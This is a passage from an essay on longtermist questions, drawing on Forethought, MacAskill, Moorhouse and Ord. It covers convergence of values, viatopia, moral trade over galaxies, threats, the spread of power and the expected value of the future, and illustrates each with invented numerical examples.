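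Without lock-in, people whose values converge late can still correct earlier mistakes. But if lock-in happens soon, later convergence will help only if earlier generations locked in very little, or locked in the freedom to reflect and change course.

Some losses might be permanent even if nobody had restricted anyone else's choices. If we value the good and the bad in a future separately, as in the first method above, an early atrocity lowers the value of the best future that later people can reach. Forethought finds this interesting but thinks it has little practical importance.

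### Aim at the island, or improve the ship?

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a near-best future to a small, distant island that humanity would have to sail to. A commenter in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* prefers to picture society as a ship already drifting through better and worse parts of the sea. The commenter agrees that the island is tiny and would support bold interventions, even ones that change people's moral psychology. But on the essays' own analysis, an expedition to the island will probably fail, so the commenter suggests improving the ship so that it reliably moves into better water, and accepting that it will probably never reach the island.

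Whether to aim for the best feasible future or for smaller improvements depends partly on the odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the future is on course to be worth 5% of the best feasible one, and that smaller improvements would raise this to 10%. If aiming for the best has a 2% chance of success and otherwise changes nothing, its expected value is about 7% (0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.05), so making smaller improvements is the better plan. If the chance of success were 10%, the expected value would be 14.5%, and aiming for the best would be the better plan.

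On MacAskill's scale, raising a future from 10% to 20% is worth exactly as much as raising it from 45% to 55%, so crossing the line into "mostly great" adds no extra value.

He also thinks committing now to any particular vision of the best future would be a great mistake. His priority is "viatopia", a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. He suggests that in a viatopia the risk of catastrophe would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions carefully with many possible futures still open. One proposal of this kind is a "long reflection", in which humanity takes time to think before doing anything irreversible.

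Building a viatopia would improve the ship, which answers a good part of the objection. It would help most with early lock-in, and it might also help people notice mistakes they all shared. The remaining disagreement is about where to stop, since the commenter would settle for a good stretch of sea, while a viatopia is meant to keep the island within reach. A ship that only moved into better water might stop in the first pleasant bay if the island lay beyond a storm.

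But a viatopia doesn't give its citizens a motive to move on to a better future. They could deliberate carefully, find the truth alien and stay where they were. They might also never agree. If Ruth and Omar still disagreed after the best possible discussion, a viatopia would be a good place for them to live, but it couldn't lead to a future that both thought near-best. A viatopia also isn't neutral between moral views. Someone who is sure that her religion is true may not want other religions to flourish, and somebody would need enough power to stop people like her from closing off the alternatives.

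### Should you seek power instead?

If values won't converge, improving everybody's ability to steer may look like a gift to people who want to go somewhere else. Forethought's comparison between seeking power and improving the future is meant to answer this worry. With its illustrative numbers, a person either multiplies a billionth of all power by a hundred or raises humanity's chance of survival by one in a hundred thousand. The gains are roughly these:

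| | Almost no convergence | Broad convergence |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeking power** | 1 in a million | Close to nothing |
| **Reducing the risk of extinction** | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in a million |

The first column shows gains as fractions of what the future would be worth if you had all the power, and the second shows them as fractions of the value of the best feasible future. Reducing extinction risk adds so little value in the first column because the future you would be saving is worth only a hundred-millionth of the maximum to you.

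With these numbers, the two careers are equally good, each in its own scenario, so Forethought's argument also depends on its claim that a person could do better than one in a hundred thousand. That claim may be true, but several other assumptions matter as much.

The table leaves out how likely each scenario is. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance of almost no convergence and a 10% chance of broad convergence should seek power unless she could reduce the risk of extinction by more than nine in a hundred thousand. So acting as if convergence were broad makes sense only for people who think broad convergence has a reasonable chance or who expect to be very effective at reducing the risk of extinction.

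The calculation also assumes a typical successful career rather than a spectacular one. Suppose an ambitious person has a one in ten thousand chance of ending up with 1% of all the power in the world. That chance alone gives her an expected share of one millionth (0.0001 × 0.01). Unfortunately, the argument doesn't cover the people whose decisions matter most. Forethought makes an exception for anybody who could multiply their power enormously, and MacAskill adds that the argument doesn't work for people who are already extremely powerful.

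However, the hundredfold gain assumes that few others are trying the same thing. Power is a share of a fixed total, and if there is no convergence, people with different values have just as much reason to seek it. If they all tried equally hard, their shares would stay about the same, and they would have wasted their careers and might have made the world more dangerous.

The two columns also measure value in different units, which matters to anyone whose reflective values would differ between the scenarios. MacAskill expects he would care about value on a cosmic scale mainly if convergence were broad. Otherwise, he expects his values would be closer to common sense. The essay gives this as a second, much more debatable reason to focus on broad convergence. If he is right about himself, he also has less reason to seek power in a world without convergence, because common-sense values don't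 require the resources of whole galaxies. This argument doesn't apply to someone whose values would be equally ambitious in both scenarios.

Finally, the two careers may not be as different as the table suggests. In Tremlett's symposium, the researcher Tyler John offers what he calls a cynical and oversimplified view that attempts to change humanity's long-term direction are just long-term power grabs by people with particular values. He still sees an advantage in them, because many people compete for power now but few try to control the distant future.

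This description fits someone who tries to fill the galaxies with happiness machines better than someone who tries to keep the decision open. But the second person also uses her influence to stop others from settling the decision their way, and she is most likely to succeed if those others expect to get some of what they want.

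## If only some people converge, can trade do the rest?

People who disagree about the future may still all get most of what they want if they trade. Forethought thinks this is the most likely route to a mostly great future if only a narrow range of futures would qualify. This route requires only partial convergence, in which a minority find the correct view of the good, want to spend most of their resources acting on it, and trade with everyone else. That minority could be as small as one person in a million, weighted by power, which today would mean about 8,000 people.

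### Vegetarians, guns and votes

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because of how farms treat animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to the world's poor and thinks animals don't matter morally. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. Paul gives up a small convenience, and the poor receive several hundred extra dollars a year. Victoria roughly doubles what she does for animals at a modest cost. Both think the deal makes the world better, though neither has changed the other's mind.

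Ord calls this moral trade, meaning trade that is possible because the parties' moral views differ. Ruth and Omar's swap of music lessons would count, since "favour your own child" gives each of them a different child to favour. Even opponents can trade in this way. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Their donations would roughly cancel out, so both prefer to send the $2,000 to Oxfam. *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (Pelc 2025), an early draft that formalises the idea, describes such deals as turning zero-sum games into positive-sum ones.

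If moral trade is so useful, it's odd that people do so little of it. Ord's main explanation is a lack of trust. Victoria has to trust that Paul isn't secretly eating bacon and that he wasn't about to become a vegetarian anyway. Checks and deposits can help prevent cheating, but no contract can show what Paul would have eaten without the deal.

Forethought expects advanced AI to remove many of these obstacles. It could make unbreakable contracts, which would prevent cheating such as secretly eating bacon, and people could have enormous numbers of AI delegates looking for deals on their behalf. It is harder to know what Paul would have eaten without a deal, but this kind of problem should matter less when people trade galaxies, because hardly anyone would give away a galaxy for nothing.

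### The Milky Way for Omar, the rest for Ruth

Suppose Omar's side wants a free, happy and varied society in the Milky Way and cares little about what happens elsewhere. Ruth's side wants as many happy beings as possible and doesn't mind where they live. Forethought uses a case like this to show how large the gains from trade could be. The numbers here are invented, except for the roughly 20 billion galaxies within reach.

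Omar's side values having the whole Milky Way at 99 points and having all the other galaxies at 1 point. Part of either is worth a proportionate share of its points. Ruth's side values every galaxy equally, with all of them worth 100 points in total.

| | Omar's side | Ruth's side |
|---|---|---|
| Each side gets half of every galaxy | 50 | 50 |
| Omar's side gets the Milky Way, Ruth's side gets the rest | 99 | Almost 100 |

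Both sides nearly double what they have, because Ruth's side gives up only half of one galaxy out of 20 billion.

Ruth's side could do well even as a small minority. If it started with 2% of everything, the same deal would take it from 2 points to almost 100, and Omar's side would still gain, going from 98 to 99. If Ruth's side started with 0.1%, Omar's side would want to keep most of the distant galaxies, but it would trade up to 9.9% of them for the last 0.1% of the Milky Way. Ruth's side could then end up with 10% of the distant galaxies, a hundred times its original share.

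That is the best Ruth's side could hope for. Ord points out that negotiation determines who gets the gains from a trade. Omar's side might see how badly Ruth's side wants distant galaxies and demand more in return.

The deal also assumes that neither side minds what the other does with its share. Omar can ignore 20 billion galaxies of happiness machines if he just thinks they are a waste. But if he thinks they are an abomination, he'll want a great deal in return for allowing them, and there may be no terms both sides would accept.

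Differences other than location can also make trade possible. Some people may want rocky planets to live on, while others want to preserve beautiful nebulae. People who care most about those now alive could take resources early and leave later ones to people willing to wait. *Stratified Utopia*, an online essay, argues that several of these differences tend to go together, so people who care about places near Earth also tend to care about the near future. That would make a division like Omar and Ruth's easier to arrange.

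People can also gain from trade when their attitudes to risk differ. The Omar who values *n* happy lives at √*n* would rather have a million for certain than a 50% chance of three million. If he holds a claim to the gamble and Ruth holds the certain million, both gain by swapping. Even very advanced societies might face such gambles, since they may not know whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy.

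Sometimes two groups can share the same resources. If Ruth's side wants bliss and another group wants wisdom, they could create beings who are both blissful and wise. Forethought calls this a hybrid good. If each group owns half of everything and values a galaxy of such beings 90% as much as a galaxy built entirely to its own taste, both can get 90% of what they want, instead of 50%, by filling every galaxy with these beings.

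### When both sides want the same galaxies

Now suppose that both sides have linear preferences, so each values every further galaxy as much as the last. Ruth's side wants to fill the galaxies with beings absorbed in something like music, and its rivals want to fill them with beings who feel something like love. Each side thinks that what the other wants is worthless.

If each side owns half the galaxies, each gets 50% of what it wants. Swapping galaxies one for one changes nothing, and any other swap helps one side exactly as much as it hurts the other. Tossing a coin for all the galaxies doesn't help either, because a 50% chance of getting them all is worth the same to each side as having half for certain. A hybrid good that combines what the two sides want might help, but only if each side values it more than half as much as its own favourite. If the best experiences are very specific,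 a being halfway between the two favourites might be worth only 10% as much to each side as its own, so both would do better to keep their own half.

Even a perfect hybrid could only double what each of two sides gets. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) points out that a hundredfold gain would require a single hybrid that was nearly ideal for a hundred different sets of values.

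People with similar values may therefore have less to offer each other than people with very different ones. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but believe in different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie and Claudia could perhaps agree on a temple in a forest. Annie and Bob can't agree on any temple, because neither thinks anyone can worship both gods at once. By the same reasoning, two utilitarians who disagree only about the best kind of pleasure could be among the worst trading partners.

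This is a serious problem because very rich people may have satisfied their other wants and be left with mostly linear ones. If trade can't do much between linear views, much depends on how many of the people with such views hold the correct one. Forethought roughly guesses that if 1 person in *N* has altruistic preferences when the bargaining takes place, altruists will make up about 10 in *N* of the people with roughly linear preferences. If *N* is 1,000, altruists would be about 1% of that group.

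If all the altruists have linear preferences, the guess implies that one person in ten has such preferences. Very little supports this figure. Few people today want things on a cosmic scale, and those who do tend to be altruistic, which might justify a number above 1. But reflection and wealth could make linear preferences common among everybody else. If everyone acquired them, the altruists' share would return to 1 in *N*. Even then, their whole share would count as support for the correct view only if they agreed with each other and were right.

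The 2026 essay describes a more hopeful kind of deal, which works best with linear preferences. Suppose a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each person values a galaxy full of copies of himself at 1, a galaxy of flourishing civilisations at 0.001, and a galaxy full of copies of somebody else at 0. Without a deal, each fills his galaxy with copies of himself and gets 1. If they all agree to create civilisations instead, each gets a million times 0.001, which is 1,000.

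Unfortunately, anyone who breaks this agreement while the others keep it gets about 1,001. The essay calls this problem "surprisingly hard to escape", even with voluntary contracts. Someone could even edit his own mind to stop valuing the civilisations, then refuse to fund them. Governments usually deal with free-riders by taxing everyone, and the essay suggests this could work here if power is widely spread and people can vote for the goals they share.

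The deal needs a large number of people who all value the same thing at least slightly. With ten owners instead of a million, a universe of civilisations would be worth only 0.01 to each of them, and they would all choose copies of themselves instead. Some people might not respond to the deal at all, such as the Omar who gives away 6% of whatever he has, regardless of how much good a dollar does. And something that everyone values a little may not be what is best. A million people seem more likely to share a weak liking for flourishing civilisations than for exactly the right experience.

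### Threats

Ord worries that moral trade could reward bad behaviour. A man who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that somebody will pay him to stop. Ord isn't very troubled by this, because if offers to pay made things worse, people would stop making them. But that reply doesn't cover someone who, without waiting for an offer, threatens to mistreat animals unless people who care about them hand over their resources.

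In an ordinary moral trade, both sides can agree that the deal leaves the world no worse. But the victim of a threat will probably think the world is worse than if the threatener had never existed, because if he gives in, his resources go to things he doesn't value, and if he refuses, the threatener may carry out the threat. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of what they own to more ruthless people, even if nobody ever carries out a threat.

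The damage from threats depends on how much bad things count compared with good ones. Forethought considers a future in which 1% of all resources go towards carrying out the worst possible threats. If a unit of bad cancels a unit of good, and everything else goes perfectly, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01, or 98% of its potential. If bad things count a hundred times as much, it is worth 0.99 − 1, or −1%, which is slightly worse than extinction.

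Threats may be hard to prevent. Most legal systems ban blackmail and threats of violence, but Forethought doubts that everyone would agree on which threats to ban, or that the resulting rules would last. It says it hasn't studied the question much. Little public work exists, partly because researchers fear that spreading knowledge about threats would make them more common.

The outlook for trade then depends on which moral view is correct. Forethought's verdicts on whether trade would lead to a mostly great future are roughly these:

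| If the correct view says that... | Some people carry out threats | Nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Value has a ceiling, good and bad count together, and bad doesn't weigh much more | Likely | Likely |
| The same, but bad weighs much more | Unlikely | Likely |
| Value has a ceiling, and good and bad count separately | Unlikely, and perhaps worse than extinction | Likely |
| Value has no ceiling, and bad doesn't weigh much more | Uncertain | Unlikely, unless other views want different resources |
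| Value has no ceiling, and bad weighs much more | Unlikely | Unlikely, unless other views want different resources |

The third row is bleak because a civilisation spread over billions of galaxies would reach the upper limit on the value of good things and, even with few threats, the lower limit on the disvalue of bad ones. If the two limits are equally far from zero, they cancel out and the future has no net value. If the lower limit is much further from zero, or doesn't exist, the future is probably worse than extinction.

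The last two rows have another problem besides threats. Ruth's side could get nearly everything from Omar's because his side was satisfied with one galaxy. Ruth's side would end up with roughly the share it started with if its rivals were as ambitious as it is.

Trade is likely to succeed despite threats only in the first row. But that row describes the easygoing views that Moorhouse and MacAskill find implausible, on which a mostly great future is not a narrow target. If the target is narrow, trade is likely to get us there only if somebody also prevents the threats.

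Forethought concludes that preventing threats would be worth considerable sacrifice, since most of the views in the table are sensitive to them. It also concludes that it would be worth giving a small share of resources to views that are easy to satisfy, because a near-best future by their standards might take one galaxy in 20 billion. This second proposal seems hard to object to, whatever one thinks of the rest of the argument.

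### How many people should decide?

Trade can help a moral view only if somebody holds it and has something to offer. For example, if most people care very little about the welfare of digital minds, a small minority who do care could pay them to treat those minds well. Ord thinks moral trade would probably improve the world even if no one had found the correct moral view, because people's views are likely to cluster around it. This argument is weaker if the correct view is as alien as Forethought suspects.

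Forethought concludes that concentrated power makes a mostly great future less likely, since a small group is less likely to include anyone with the correct view. Oscar D, commenting on MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary, pointed out that this reason is not quite enough, because if chance picks the rulers, a small group is also more likely to contain an unusually high proportion of people with good values. In that case, people with good values hold the same share of power on average however many rulers there are, but their share varies more when there are fewer rulers.

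But higher variance is bad if the value of the future is a concave function of the share of power in good hands, so that each equal increase in the share adds less value than the one before. Trade would make the function concave, because a minority could get most of what it wants by trading. MacAskill replied that this was the argument he had intended.

In the galaxies example, suppose Ruth's side is right about value, but only one person in a hundred belongs to it and everyone else is on Omar's side. With the best possible deal, 1% of the power is just enough to get Ruth's side nearly all the distant galaxies. If a single ruler is picked at random, the ruler has a 1% chance of being on Ruth's side, so the future has an expected value of about 1% of its potential. With ten equally powerful rulers, the chance that at least one is on Ruth's side is about 10%, and one is enough to make that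 deal. With a hundred rulers, the chance is 63%.

In all three cases, Ruth's side holds 1% of the power on average. Without trade, the expected value would also be about 1% in each case, so concentrating power would not lower it (ignoring the fact that rulers aren't picked by chance). This argument for spreading power out is therefore only as strong as the case for trade.

Moorhouse added, however, that views on which good things have diminishing value tend to be more sensitive to bad things, and that more decision-makers might mean more people able to produce something terrible. He also tentatively suggested that having more trading partners might help even people with linear preferences.

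The 2026 essay gives an unusual reason why even a dictator might fund shared goods. In a large enough universe, many beings may make decisions in much the same way as the dictator does. If he funds something that they all value, this is evidence that they are funding it too. He would need to find this reasoning persuasive, though, and the essay's authors disagree about how strong the effect would be.

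Spreading power widely doesn't guarantee that people can trade. Under majority rule, Omar's side could ban happiness machines everywhere. Timing also matters. Forethought mostly has in mind deals over claims to galaxies that nobody has reached yet. If people bargained now, many would be content with a comfortable life and could leave the galaxies to others. Once they were rich enough to have everything else, they might want the galaxies too. People might also find it easier to agree on a fair procedure now, before they know where their own reflection will lead. But an early bargain commits them before they have done much thinking.

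*Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that the far future doesn't need radical new institutions. Markets can go on allocating goods, and democracies can go on paying for public goods, correcting errors and accommodating disagreement. The paper calls viatopia and the long reflection "faint-heartedly liberal" because they sound liberal in the abstract but could become illiberal once someone tried to set them up. This is a fair worry about any plan that asks humanity to wait while it thinks. But markets have existed for a very long time, and Ord finds strikingly little moral trade in them and almost no mechanisms for arranging it. In 2012 a website offered to cancel out donations to the Republicans and the Democrats and send the money to charity instead. It closed before anyone could trade, apparently because of unresolved legal questions. Existing institutions would need considerable changes to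 handle Ruth and Omar's deal.

### How good should we expect the future to be?

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill estimated that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. He raised this to nearly 10% after hearing some of the arguments about convergence and trade, then settled on 5–10% after studying them further.

These figures are personal judgements, not calculations. MacAskill calls the latest one his "own best guess". He also says that trade and partial convergence are enough to lift the value comfortably above 1% "at least when putting s-risks to the side", that is, leaving out futures with suffering on an enormous scale. He rightly calls this a big caveat, given what threats could do.

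An expected value of 7% could mean that the future is certain to achieve 7% of its potential, or that it has a 7% chance of being near-best and is otherwise worth almost nothing. The researcher Carl Shulman made a related point in a comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary of *No Easy Eutopia*. He argued that if the value of the future depends on getting a great many factors right, people will still get plenty of them wrong whatever we fix. We might make the future ten times better and only move it from a ten-billionth of its potential to a billionth.

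Shulman thinks far more is at stake in worlds where wealth, better reasoning and better bargaining would lead people to get things right. In those worlds, the most useful thing is to prevent disruptions, such as a permanent dictatorship with whimsical aims. Suppose there is a 7% chance that we live in such a world and reach a near-best future, and that otherwise the future will be worth a ten-billionth of its potential. Making the bad futures ten times better would add less than a billionth of that potential to the expected value. Raising the 7% to 7.1% would add about a thousandth, which is about a million times as much.

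MacAskill agreed in part, but said it depends on how many factors there are. He thought Shulman was right if there are a hundred, but that if there are five, improving one might make a real difference, especially if society has already got the other four right. If each of the five is at half its best level, for example, the future is worth about 3% of its potential, and perfecting one only raises this to about 6%. If the other four are already perfect, perfecting the last one raises it from 50% to 100%.

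MacAskill also thinks Shulman's argument applies only to worlds that are promising because people there would find the best view and promote it. A world could instead look promising because the correct moral view is easy to satisfy. In that case, he doesn't think we can conclude that more is at stake, because stakes are so hard to compare across moral views.
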